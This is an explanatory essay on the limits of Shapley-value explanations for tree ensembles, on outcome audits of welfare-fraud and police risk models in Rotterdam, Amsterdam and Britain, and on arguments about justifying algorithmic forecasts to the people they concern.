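This calculation doesn't work for an ensemble's shares, even though they look the same. Suppose two models use the same two independent yes/no inputs, a and b, each equal to 1 half the time. The first model outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, as a small tree could. The second is a formula.

| | "1 if both are 1" | −0.5 + 0.75a + 0.75b |
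|---|---|---|
| Output when a = 1 and b = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average output | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value of a | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Shapley value of b | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Output if b changes to 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

A person with both inputs at 1 would receive the same explanation from either model. If b then changes from 1 to 0, subtracting its share from the output predicts 0.625, which is wrong for both models. The prediction for the formula can be corrected by subtracting twice b's share, because the average value of b is one half and the change from 1 to 0 is twice the distance from 1 to that average. The tree has no such correction because the effect of b depends on a.

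### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that the problem affects any method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if its shares add up to the forecast minus the average. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate effects, each input's share depends only on that input's effect.

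They prove that for any share and any behaviour near a person's own value, there is a model that has both. A model with one input shows why. Suppose a quarter of suspects fall in each of these age bands, and two trees give them these scores:

| Age | Tree 1 | Tree 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 21 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 21–24 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 25–34 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 35 or over | 0 | 0 |

Both trees have an average score of 0.4 and give the 22-year-old a score of 0.6, so his age has a share of +0.2 in each. When he turns 25, his score rises in the first tree and falls in the second. The share doesn't show which way his score moves near his own age, because it is measured against the average for everyone, including people over 35.

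Bilodeau and colleagues then treat the reader of an explanation as someone running a test, such as "does raising this input raise the output?" The test's sensitivity is the lowest chance of a correct "yes" for any model where the answer is yes, and its specificity is the lowest chance of a correct "no" for any model where the answer is no. For any test that uses only the shares,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

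A coin toss achieves equality, with both at one half. The theorem assumes that the model could be any function in a wide class, including those made of connected straight lines. This holds for neural networks but not for tree ensembles, whose outputs move in steps. The two trees above show that the same difficulty arises with steps.

These are worst cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained models. They fitted ten neural networks to each of five data tables and three image sets. They then used SHAP to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether small changes in an input would affect the output at all. In almost every test, SHAP did little better than guessing. Taking the slope of the output at the person's own values sometimes did much better on the tables. This does not work for a forest, because its output is flat between cuts and its slope is therefore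 almost always zero. Nobody seems to have repeated these tests on tree ensembles.

They propose changing the input and running the model again instead. They calculate that if a network's output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 runs would detect a response to any of ten inputs over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For one input of a forest, far fewer runs give an exact answer, because the output can change only at a cut. Trees A, B and C cut age at 19, 21 and 25, so four runs cover every possible age. One run is enough to tell a suspect what the forecast would have been with one fewer arrest.

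Because very different models can produce the same shares, a builder could also deliberately choose a model whose explanations hide what it does.

### Irrelevant inputs with the largest shares

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva compare Shapley values with the sufficient reasons of the previous section. They call an input relevant to a case if it appears in at least one minimal sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), their first paper on the subject, shows that an irrelevant input can have a non-zero Shapley value and a relevant one a value of zero.

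*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) describes a tree with four yes/no inputs that outputs 1 only if input 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. When all four inputs are 0, the output is 0. Changing input 2, 3 or 4 switches the output to 1, and the zeros on those three inputs form the only minimal sufficient reason, so input 1 is irrelevant to this case. Yet input 1 has a Shapley value of 0.172, which is larger in magnitude than the −0.120 assigned to each of the others.

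They then checked all 65,534 non-constant rules on four yes/no inputs. In 61.7% of the rules, an irrelevant input had a larger share than a relevant one in at least one case. In 1.9%, an irrelevant input had the largest share. These percentages exaggerate how often a person would meet the problem, because a rule counts even if it fails in only one of its 16 cases. By their totals, the first fault affects at most 10% of cases and the second about 0.16%. The count also weights every rule equally, and most look nothing like a model trained on real records. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases exist for any number of yes/no inputs, and *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) extends them to other types of input and to more than two classes.

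The critics wrote most of this literature, and they also raised the main objection they answer, that input 1's share has the opposite sign from the others. They respond that input 1 plays no part in making the output 0 or in changing it.

A better defense of the method is that, if nothing else is known, learning that input 1 is 0 doubles the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8, because the tree never outputs 1 when input 1 is 1. A positive share is a reasonable way to record this. The example is also consistent with the principle that an input without influence gets a share of zero. Input 1 does influence the tree, though not in this case, because changing it would switch the output if input 2 were 1.

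According to this reply, Shapley values and sufficient reasons measure different things, and neither is a mistake. But that means the input with the largest share may not have decided the case, which is what matters most to the person with the forecast. A custody officer who reads "input 1: 0.172" at the top of a list will probably assume that input 1 decided it.

The critics have since proposed a repair in *The Explanation Game* (2025), which still divides credit among the inputs but uses logic-based explanations to redefine what the shares measure. One way to do this would be to score a set of inputs 1 if it guarantees the forecast and 0 if it doesn't. In the four-input example, inputs 2, 3 and 4 would then get a third each and input 1 would get nothing. This would be slow for a forest, because checking whether a set guarantees a voted forecast is coNP-complete. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva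 (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, still hold that SHAP lacks rigour and can mislead people who make important decisions.

### Rankings that change when the model is refitted

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when inputs carry nearly the same information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose a police force can fit two equally accurate models, one relying mostly on past arrests and the other on past convictions. A faithful ranking must put arrests first for one model and convictions first for the other, but a stable ranking must use the same order for both, so it will be wrong about one of them. The force can avoid this conflict only by leaving the two inputs unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete.

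A police force that retrained its model every year could therefore report a new "most important factor" even though suspects' behaviour hadn't changed. A regression has the same weakness, because its weights on two closely correlated inputs can change a lot from one sample to the next.

### Uses that don't depend on what-if answers

Shapley values are more useful for studying a model across many cases. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), also about TreeSHAP, recommends combining many individual explanations to show a model's overall structure. This can reveal interactions that a single explanation hides. In the two-input example, a's share is 0.375 under both models when both inputs are 1. When a is 1 and b is 0, a's share is still 0.375 under the formula but only 0.125 under the tree. An auditor who plotted a's share for everyone with a = 1 would see one value for the formula and two for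 the tree, a sign that the tree's inputs interact.

Economists can also test whether the shares are related to what happened. In a Bank of England staff paper, *An interpretable machine learning workflow with an application to economic forecasting*, Buckmann and Joseph (2022) forecast changes in American unemployment one year ahead. They compared linear models with boosted trees and neural networks, and found the more flexible models more accurate. They then divided each forecast into Shapley values and used those values as inputs to an ordinary regression to explain the actual outcomes, a step called Shapley regression. If a variable's shares tend to be high when unemployment later rises, it gets a positive weight, and a standard significance test shows whether chance could easily have produced that weight.

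The test checks whether the shares, taken as a summary of what the model learned, help to explain the outcomes. It doesn't show that changing a variable would change unemployment. Buckmann and Joseph also found that a small set of variables chosen by experts gave the best compromise between accuracy and readability, so the method didn't remove the need to choose inputs carefully.

*SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) divides up a change in a model's average forecast instead of one person's forecast. For example, a lender might want to know why its approval rate has moved. For a single tree, the average depends only on the fraction of people who pass each test among those who reach it. Suppose that in tree A, the share of people with two or more arrests rises from 40% to 50%, and the share of that group who are under 25 rises from 30% to 40%. The forecast rearrest rate then rises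 from 12% to 20%. Averaging over the two orders in which the changes could have occurred attributes 3.5 percentage points of the rise to arrests and 4.5 to age.

In an ensemble, the average also depends on all the other trees. SHAPSHIFT analyses each tree separately, adds an "unexplained" term for changes in the other trees, and reports the tree with the smallest such term. In a forest of 100 trees trained on breast cancer records, the forecast rate of malignant tumours was 25.3 points lower for later cases than for those from the first month. The unexplained part ranged from 0.4% of the change for the best tree to 31.2% for the worst. Using the best tree, SHAPSHIFT attributed most of the fall to a larger proportion of samples with a low score for normal nucleoli, a feature of the cells.

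The 0.4% may make the method look more accurate than it is, because the unexplained term is a net figure. If the ensemble's forecasts rise in some leaves of the chosen tree and fall in others, the changes can cancel, and picking the best of 100 trees makes a chance cancellation more likely. Even so, the method is suited to explaining why HART forecast high risk more often in 2013 than in the construction data, a question Urwin left open. It could have shown which changes in the mix of suspects contributed to the rise.

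### Whether the shares help people decide

Lundberg and colleagues showed the first fever-and-cough tree to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60 points. The most common response was an equal split, which matches the Shapley values. This is evidence that the method fits people's sense of fair credit in a very simple case, but not that seeing the shares improves anyone's decisions.

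In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019), Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy asked 159 participants to judge whether a model's alerts were correct, sometimes with SHAP explanations and sometimes without. Participants' performance did not differ significantly between the two conditions, and they relied mainly on the model's confidence score.

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus and colleagues (2021) worked with professional fraud analysts and a model already in use. The analysts were most accurate, though slowest, when they saw only the transaction data. Their accuracy fell when they also saw the model's score, and explanations from SHAP or either of two rival methods recovered only some of the loss.

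## Auditing a model by its results

An auditor can test a model without an explanation of how it works by comparing its forecasts with what later happened. This outcome audit needs only a list of cases that records both, and the procedure is the same for a forest of 509 trees as for a points score on a card. Some auditors can also run the model on made-up cases to see how its output responds when one fact changes.

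### What a table of results can show

The first check is accuracy on cases that the builders didn't use. Accuracy counts every error equally, so an auditor should also count false alarms and misses separately and compare their ratio with the one the agency wanted. The trade-off that Durham built into HART's forest didn't carry over to new suspects. By Urwin's figures, HART made about 2.8 wrong high-risk forecasts in the construction data for each serious offender it rated lower, but only 2.2 in 2013.

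Another check is calibration, which compares predicted risks with actual rates. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 people a 30% risk of rearrest, about 30 of them will be rearrested. A model can rank people well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, doubling a set of accurate risks between 5% and 40% would leave the ranking unchanged but make every figure wrong. Kent and colleagues write that studies of risk tools largely overlook calibration. They cite a finding that COMPAS, developed mainly on men, systematically overestimated women's risk.

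Auditors can also compare error rates between groups. Suppose a model forecasts rearrest for some members of two groups of 100 people.

| | Flagged, rearrested | Flagged, not rearrested | Not flagged, rearrested | Not flagged, not rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Group B | 16 | 4 | 16 | 64 |

The model correctly predicts the outcome for 80 people in each group, and in both groups 80% of those it flags are rearrested. But it flags 10 of the 50 people in group A who are not rearrested (20%), and only 4 of the 68 in group B (6%). It also misses a fifth of the rearrests in group A and half of those in group B.

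These gaps arise because half of group A is rearrested, compared with 32% of group B. Kent and colleagues cite a proof that when groups have different rates, a model can't be calibrated for both and have equal false-alarm and miss rates, except in very special cases such as perfect prediction. This conflict was at the core of the dispute over COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was almost twice as likely to wrongly label Black defendants high risk as it was white defendants. The developer replied that the groups' recorded reoffending rates differed. The proof concerns only the counts, so it applies equally to a logistic regression.

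An auditor should repeat these checks over time and after each retraining. But a model in use affects the outcomes that people later judge it by. If the police visit a high-risk man more often and he doesn't reoffend, the records will show a false alarm, even if the visits stopped him. A model retrained on those records may then rate similar men as low risk.

### Rotterdam's fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking benefit rules, deliberately or by mistake. Each year it investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people, sometimes with a home visit. The model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, was a boosted tree ensemble with 315 inputs, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It had 500 trees with up to nine tests each, or at most 4,500 tests, about a thousandth of HART's total.

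Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, examined the model with the magazine WIRED. After nearly two years of requests and negotiation, they had the source code, the list of inputs, internal evaluations and the model file. The city refused to release the training data and sent charts of each input instead, but the code behind the charts accidentally contained the individual records. The records did not include names or the outcomes of the investigations.

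The reporters first scored the unaltered records and compared how often different groups fell in the top 10% of scores. Then they made two copies of the records, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. They did the same for the other inputs, changing linked inputs together because, for example, a person with two children must also count as a parent. They found more than 130 such links.

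| Comparison | Records as they stood | Only the named fact changed |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of women minus that of men | 0.01 | Almost 0.02 |
| Parents' share of high scores, relative to their share of the records | Almost 1.7 times | 1.09 times (one child) |
| Chance of a high score without passing the Dutch language requirement, relative to passing | Almost 2 times | Over 1.5 times |

Comparing groups in the records would have overstated the direct effect of parenthood, because most of the gap came from other facts common among parents, such as past relationships. It would also have understated the effect of gender, because other differences between men and women partly hid it.

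Age had the largest effect. Changing it alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. Changing all the inputs on Dutch proficiency together made people 2.2 times as likely to get a high score. When Lighthouse Reports gave everyone the traits of a migrant mother, the model flagged more than five times as many people as when everyone had the traits of a single Dutch man. Some of the resulting profiles were implausible, such as someone over 60 with a young child, but tests on a second, artificial set of records gave mostly similar results.

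In a summary republished by the Pulitzer Center, the reporters say that the model discriminates by ethnicity and gender. The tests show a direct effect for gender, but the evidence on ethnicity relies on language as a proxy. However, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selection by language to be indirect discrimination by origin.

Without data on outcomes, the reporters couldn't calculate false-alarm rates or find out whether the groups with high scores broke the rules more often. The city's own evaluation found the model 50% better than random selection. Random checks found a breach in about 21% of cases, so if the 50% refers to that rate, about 32% of the people the model selected had broken a rule. An outside expert called the model's performance "essentially random guessing". That would be too harsh if the 32% is right, but the model is still a weak basis for searching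 someone's home.

Rotterdam accepted the general findings and said it had reached similar conclusions in its own tests. According to a companion article from the Pulitzer Center, the city had already suspended the model in 2021, after government-backed auditors warned that some inputs risked biased results and that residents couldn't tell whether the model had flagged them. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that anyone could have identified the biases before launch by studying the input categories. That check needs only a list of inputs, but it can't show how large an effect is, or that gender mattered much less than age.

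### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, which selected new welfare applications for investigation. The city used an explainable boosting machine, a model whose scoring people can read, and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Its 15 inputs included the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

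According to Lighthouse Reports, privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the reporters' tests itself and returned the counts. The first version of the model gave these results:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
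| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who didn't need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and better on the fourth. The city chose to equalise the second because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. But among applicants who didn't need investigating, the non-Dutch ones would still be more likely to be flagged. The counts imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch ones didn't need investigating. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of each group, it would have flagged 37% of the non-Dutch applicants who didn't need investigating, compared with 28% of the Dutch ones.

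To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse for the other applications. This weakened the link in the data between nationality and deserving investigation. Before the change, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality. Afterwards that gap nearly disappeared, but the gap between parents and other applicants widened.

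In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on about 1,600 new applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the aim was to flag fewer, and it was barely better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

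The model flagged too many people, probably because more than half of its training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. That would have made its scores too high for ordinary applicants, so too many exceeded the fixed limit of 0.56. Rotterdam's training data had a similar problem: about half of the cases involved a breach, compared with 21% in random checks. If the training cases differed from the random checks only in their share of breaches, a score of 0.6 meant a real risk of about 29%. But Rotterdam investigated the people with the highest scores, whatever those scores were, so the inflated scores didn't increase the number of investigations.

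The reversed bias is harder to explain, because the model didn't change during the pilot. The applicants may have differed from the earlier ones, or the staff who decided which flags were wrong may have judged differently. The city admitted that its labels depended on subjective interpretation. The reversal could also be due to chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged about 15% of everyone, a gap of 22% between the sexes would arise by chance about one time in ten. The published accounts give no margin of error.

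The city official in charge of social affairs stopped the project in November 2023. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The city went back to its caseworkers. By its own analysis, they were more likely to wrongly investigate women and Dutch nationals, the groups that the model had also wrongly flagged more often in the pilot. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official public entry for Smart Check, lists the model as out of use, but after its last change in September 2025 it still said that the model treats most groups more equally than staff do and selects applications better.

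### What readability added

Being able to read the model did little to reveal these faults. In the pilot, Smart Check wrongly flagged women more often, but nobody could have found this bias by reading its scales, because gender wasn't one of its inputs. For the same reason, a test that changed only an applicant's gender would have shown no effect. Finding the bias required counting errors by group, which is just as easy to do for a forest.

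A readable model saves some testing. An auditor can read directly from Smart Check's scales how its score responds to more assets or another address, whereas the Rotterdam reporters had to score altered copies of the records. A readable model could also help auditors find which input causes a gap and then remove or reshape its scale. But neither published account traces the reversed bias to a particular input, so this advantage remains untested in Amsterdam.

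Readability may have helped more before launch. The city showed its plans to a council of benefit recipients and their advocates, whose objections led it to drop some inputs, including age. People can object to a list of 15 inputs much more easily than to a list of 315, but that depends on the number of inputs, not the type of model.

### A later audit of Universal Credit advances

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has since audited a model of its own, which flags possible fraud and error in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. A caseworker reviews each flagged request. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that the department has used the model since 2021–22 and checks it for fairness every week.

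The Canary reports that the department's fairness assessment found that the model refers non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals. On its own, this could reflect different rates of fraud. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes the department's admission that the model is also more likely to refer people aged 35 and over, although those referrals are less likely to be correct. A higher rate of fraud among older claimants would not explain why their referrals are wrong more often.

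Age was also the only protected characteristic for which the department had enough data to fully measure the potential for discrimination. An agency that collects no data on disability, for example, can't find out whether its model wrongly flags disabled people more often.

### Queries, outcomes and training records

The audits differed in what the auditors could see, and each kind of access supports different conclusions.

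| Access | What an auditor can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries alone | How the output responds to chosen changes in the inputs | Whether forecasts are right, and how often each kind of case occurs |
| Queries with outcome data | Also accuracy, calibration, and false alarms and misses by group | Why an error occurs, and how the model treats people missing from the data |
| Full model with its training records | Also every cut the model makes, how many past cases support a forecast, and how the agency selected those cases | Whether the recorded outcomes are themselves correct |

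The last row assumes that the training records include outcomes. Rotterdam's didn't, so the reporters couldn't assess the model's errors even though they had the whole model. In Amsterdam, the reporters received only counts from the city's records, but they could use those to calculate every error rate in the earlier table. They had to trust that the city had run the tests properly, and the city's later runs didn't fully match its earlier results.

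Outcome data also have a gap. A welfare agency usually learns whether someone broke the rules only if it investigates, so its records contain few of the breaches that the model missed. Random investigations fill this gap. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), an independent Dutch committee's advice on the Rotterdam case, recommends using random samples alongside any model to prevent feedback loops. The committee also judged boosted trees too complex to meet its requirements for explanation.

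The training records for Rotterdam's model showed that only 52 of its roughly 12,700 training cases were people under 27, although age was the model's most important input. A representative set would have had about 880. Querying the model could not have revealed this shortage, because a query shows that a 25-year-old gets a high score but not how few people that score is based on.

### Rare combinations of inputs

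Outcome audits also work poorly for small groups, such as those 52 people. Suppose half of them had broken no rule, and the model's actual false-alarm rate for such people was 20%. Among 26 people, chance could easily produce between two and nine false alarms, or a measured rate between 8% and 35%. If the auditor then looked only at young mothers with poor Dutch, the group might be empty.

The number of combinations of facts grows much faster than any set of records. Twenty yes/no facts about a person can combine in 1,048,576 ways, but Rotterdam had about 30,000 welfare recipients. Before Amsterdam's pilot, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could treat migrants and women fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes, and that nobody would be likely to notice.

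If a formula has 20 yes/no inputs and no interactions, an auditor who can see its probabilities can work it out with 21 queries, one for a starting case and one for each changed input. The log-odds for every other combination follow by addition. If the model may also contain interactions between pairs of inputs, the auditor needs 211 queries, and if it may contain interactions of every size, the auditor must try all 1,048,576 combinations. Rotterdam's reporters couldn't try every combination of 315 inputs, so they chose profiles using their single-input results and interviews with people the city had investigated. They would have missed an odd result for a profile they didn't try.

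Someone with the model file can search more thoroughly, and a solver can sometimes prove that no combination of inputs breaks a given rule. But neither can show whether an unusual forecast is correct. Checking that requires outcomes for real people with the same combination, and there may be only three of them, as in the leaves of the Philadelphia tree. In a formula, the weight on age comes from everyone in the data, so an error in it affects many people and shows up in the overall results, whereas a deep tree can make an error that affects only the few people who reach one leaf.

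The formula can also be wrong about rare cases. If young parents differ from what their age and parenthood separately suggest, a formula without an interaction between the two will be wrong about all of them, and the audit may miss this error too if the data include few young parents. But the auditor can at least work out in advance what the formula will forecast for them.

### Checks for police tools

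ALGO-CARE, the checklist that Oswald and colleagues proposed, groups its questions for a police force under eight headings.

| Heading | Main questions |
|---|---|
| Advisory | Does an officer keep the discretion to decide? |
| Lawful | What policing purpose justifies the tool and its effect on privacy? Did the force obtain its data lawfully? |
| Granularity | Are the categories detailed enough and the data good enough? How often should the force refresh them? |
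| Ownership | Can the force access and change the code and data? |
| Challengeable | What audits will look for bias after launch? How do people learn that the force used the tool? |
| Accuracy | Can the force revalidate the tool periodically and justify its false positives and negatives? |
| Responsible | Is the tool's use fair, transparent, accountable and in the public interest? |
| Explainable | Is there information on the rule and on each factor's effect? Can an expert explain and justify the tool? |

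An outcome audit provides the evidence for "Accuracy" and some of the evidence for "Challengeable". The checklist sets no pass marks, so a police force that could justify the errors could accept a tool whose high-risk forecasts are wrong two times in three, as HART's were. Only "Explainable" is clearly harder to meet with a forest than with a points score. It requires an account of how each factor affects the result, like that in a gravity matrix, a table police use to weigh the seriousness of an offence.

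The study by Kent and colleagues compares four tools: HART, COMPAS, OASys and the Active Risk Management System (ARMS), which police in England and Wales use for registered sex offenders. It reports the conclusions of 18 experts and contains no new accuracy figures. The experts identified ten challenges: how developers report accuracy, the trade-off between types of error, validation in the right population, demographic inputs, thresholds, transparency, officers' own judgement, presenting group averages as individual predictions, the burden of collecting data, and retraining.

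Most of these apply to all four tools, and some of the worst gaps in checking involve the simpler ones. Kent and colleagues found no evidence of independent evaluation of OASys, which uses regression. ARMS doesn't calculate a forecast. An officer rates 11 factors, combines them with a separate actuarial score and decides on a priority. Two officers can rate the same man differently, so when a rating proves wrong, an auditor can't easily tell whether the error came from the tool or the officer. HART was easier to audit in this respect because it was consistent.

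Kent and colleagues also write that publishing the code would not make a forest like HART transparent, because isolating each variable's weight becomes impossible as the model updates itself from its data. But HART's trees stayed fixed in use, so an auditor could have repeated any test on them. Their practical advice doesn't depend on that claim. They recommend validating the tool independently before launch and regularly checking its accuracy by group. They also recommend recording how often officers override the tool and in which direction, because the decisions that affect people come from the officer and the tool together.

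A simple score needs the same checks of accuracy, calibration, group error rates, the balance of false alarms and misses, and stability. Tests that change one input are still valid, but anyone who has the score's formula can read the result from it directly. Dutch municipalities used such a score for years to look for welfare fraud. It was a spreadsheet known as the fraud scorecard, and its risk factors included education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes how reporters spent four months obtaining it through freedom of information laws. They found that some municipalities still used the same calculation in other software after the scorecard was phased out nationally in 2020.

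## Justifying a forecast to the person it concerns

Audits show how a model performs across many cases. A person whose loan or bail depends on a forecast usually wants a reason for the decision in their own case and a way to dispute it. An explanation of the model sometimes gives such a reason, but an accurate explanation can also be irrelevant to what the person wants to know.

### A refused loan

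Suppose a lender's boosted trees give a woman a 12% probability of default, and the lender refuses anyone above 10%. She has applied for credit six times in three months. If she asks what caused the forecast, the lender can rerun the model with two applications instead of six. The forecast drops to 8%, so the four extra applications pushed it above the lender's limit.

She can also ask whether the model is reliable. Under older, looser rules, the lender accepted 1,000 people for whom the model would have forecast a default risk of about 12%, and 118 of them defaulted. The forecast is therefore well calibrated for people like her.

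Neither answer shows that the lender should refuse her. She applied six times because she was comparing offers for a single loan, and about 88 of every 100 people with her forecast repay. The 10% limit comes from the lender's accounts. If one default costs as much as nine repaid loans earn, lending to people whose risk of default is above 10% loses money. Whether a lender may count comparison shopping against someone, or should offer her a more expensive loan instead of refusing her, depends on law and fairness, and the trees contain no information about either.

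A model can do well on some of these questions and badly on others. A scorecard that deducts points for owning an old phone shows what caused a refusal, but it may predict nothing. A well-tested ensemble can be reliable even if nobody knows why it refused a particular applicant. A score based on postcode might be easy to understand and accurate but still be an unacceptable ground for refusal, because postcode stands in for ethnicity.

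### Readable models and proven ones

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019). She reasons that an explanation that matched a complex model everywhere would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong about some cases. This is a good argument against surrogate models but a weaker one against sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations, which are exactly true of the part of a forest's behavior they describe.

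Rudin's practical argument, that people can find errors in their own records when the calculation is short, is harder to answer. Clerks mistype records, and in the invented rearrest formula, someone with two arrests whose file shows three can see that the extra one added 0.4 to his log-odds. Rudin proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs as well. A milder rule would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. Durham never made that comparison, and even the milder rule would have required it.

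Being able to read a model doesn't justify its forecasts, though. The Dutch fraud scorecard was a spreadsheet, so a critic could see that it used gender and object, but that didn't make the use of gender any fairer.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the medical ethicist Alex John London argues instead that careful testing for a specific use can matter more than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium without fully knowing why it helps. Trials and experience show that such drugs work, while plausible theories have led doctors to harmful treatments. London concludes that insisting on explanations may deprive patients of the more accurate tool.

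The comparison with drugs weakens outside medicine. A patient and a doctor both want the right diagnosis, and the patient can decline treatment. But a lender gains by refusing a borrower who would probably have repaid, and a suspect can't decline a risk forecast. Drug trials also test whether patients do better, whereas most tests of risk models only check whether the forecast came true. HART and Amsterdam's Smart Check fall short of London's own standard, given their results on new cases.

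*Against Interpretability* (Maya Krishnan, 2020) argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as preventing discrimination, and that other means may serve as well. The audits in Rotterdam and Amsterdam support her on discrimination, since the reporters found the gaps by counting and by changing inputs. Her point extends to some individual complaints. A person who suspects a wrong entry needs to see the data and have someone correct it and rerun the model, which works for a forest as well as for a formula. But Rotterdam's model had 315 inputs, and a person who doesn't know which of them mattered may not know where to look for an error.

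### Asking the same of officials

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics hold algorithms to a higher standard than people. People can't observe their own brains, and the reasons they give for a decision are often reconstructions. Judges are only expected to give ordinary reasons, such as "he has failed to appear twice before". Zerilli and colleagues think algorithms should only have to provide explanations at that level. The alternative to a model is usually a person whose judgement nobody can inspect, as in Amsterdam, where the city's own figures suggested that caseworkers wrongly investigated women more often.

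Günther and Kasirzadeh reply in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022) that it is right to ask more of an algorithm than of a person in some settings, including self-driving vehicles.

It seems reasonable to require an easy test of a risk model that can't be run on people, even if the model turns out to be no worse than they are. An officer's odd habit affects only that officer's cases, while a flaw in Durham's model could affect any of the more than 22,000 forecasts made with the same 509 trees. A model can use only the inputs its builders gave it, so it can't take into account that a suspect was in hospital on the night in question, as an officer who hears of it can. A model is also much easier to examine. An auditor can change the recorded sex of every suspect in the file and run the model again, but nobody can make an officer decide the same case again with no memory of the first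 decision.

Justifying a forecast to the person it concerns requires access to the model, but the model doesn't have to be readable. A builder can deny access to a points score as easily as to a tree ensemble.

### Acting on a decision and contesting it

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh argues that people subject to powerful institutions have a right to explanation because they have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy". They need to know an institution's rules to plan around them, and to challenge a decision when the institution has misapplied a rule or the rule is bad. To challenge a decision, they also need to know what the rule is meant to achieve.

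People who want to contest a forecast need a different explanation from those who want to plan ahead. Learning that one fewer arrest would have changed his forecast may help a suspect contest the record, but it doesn't help him plan. A borrower who is told "With two recent credit applications instead of six, you would have been accepted" knows what to change, but even honest advice can be worthless by the time she reapplies if the lender retrains its model every few months. The same is true of a scorecard, although a published one would at least show her that the points had changed.

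Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, argue that decision-makers have duties of consideration as well as a duty to explain. Duties of consideration concern both what decision-makers know and how they decide. A lender, for example, should have good grounds for believing that a refusal rests on facts that properly bear on it. The lender has this duty even if the applicant never asks for an explanation.

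On this view, an official who passes on a score without knowing what drives it may wrong the applicant, even if software produces a faithful explanation the next day. But using a readable model wouldn't be enough to meet the official's duty. A clerk who adds up the points on a scorecard without asking why postcode is there has considered the applicant no better than one who runs a forest. A lender with an ensemble can also leave out inputs it couldn't defend and have a solver check beforehand, for example, that higher income never lowers anyone's score. It can't easily establish that the model uses every combination of acceptable inputs in an acceptable way. That belief is easier to justify for a short formula, which has few combinations to consider.

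### Judged by other people's records

Someone refused a loan may object that she has never missed a payment and that the lender is punishing her for what strangers did. Her objection applies fully to a readable score such as a logistic regression, because the weight on age comes from other people's records and the lender scores her as if she were one of them. Linear regression and a forest that averages its trees can both be written as weighted combinations of past outcomes, so neither forecast is more individual than the other.

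Frederick Schauer argues in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that decisions which look individual also rest on generalisations. A loan officer who trusts a firm handshake and ten years in the same job relies on beliefs about people with those traits. If Schauer is right, an interviewer who abandons statistics still uses generalisations, but they are no longer recorded.

Narrower groups provide weaker evidence, though a defender of tree ensembles might claim that using them treats people more individually. Some leaves in the Philadelphia tree hold only three past cases. If people of a certain type have a 40% reoffending rate, a leaf with three of them will contain a majority of reoffenders about 35% of the time. The other trees correct some of these accidents, but nobody can tell the person in the leaf whether they did so in his case.

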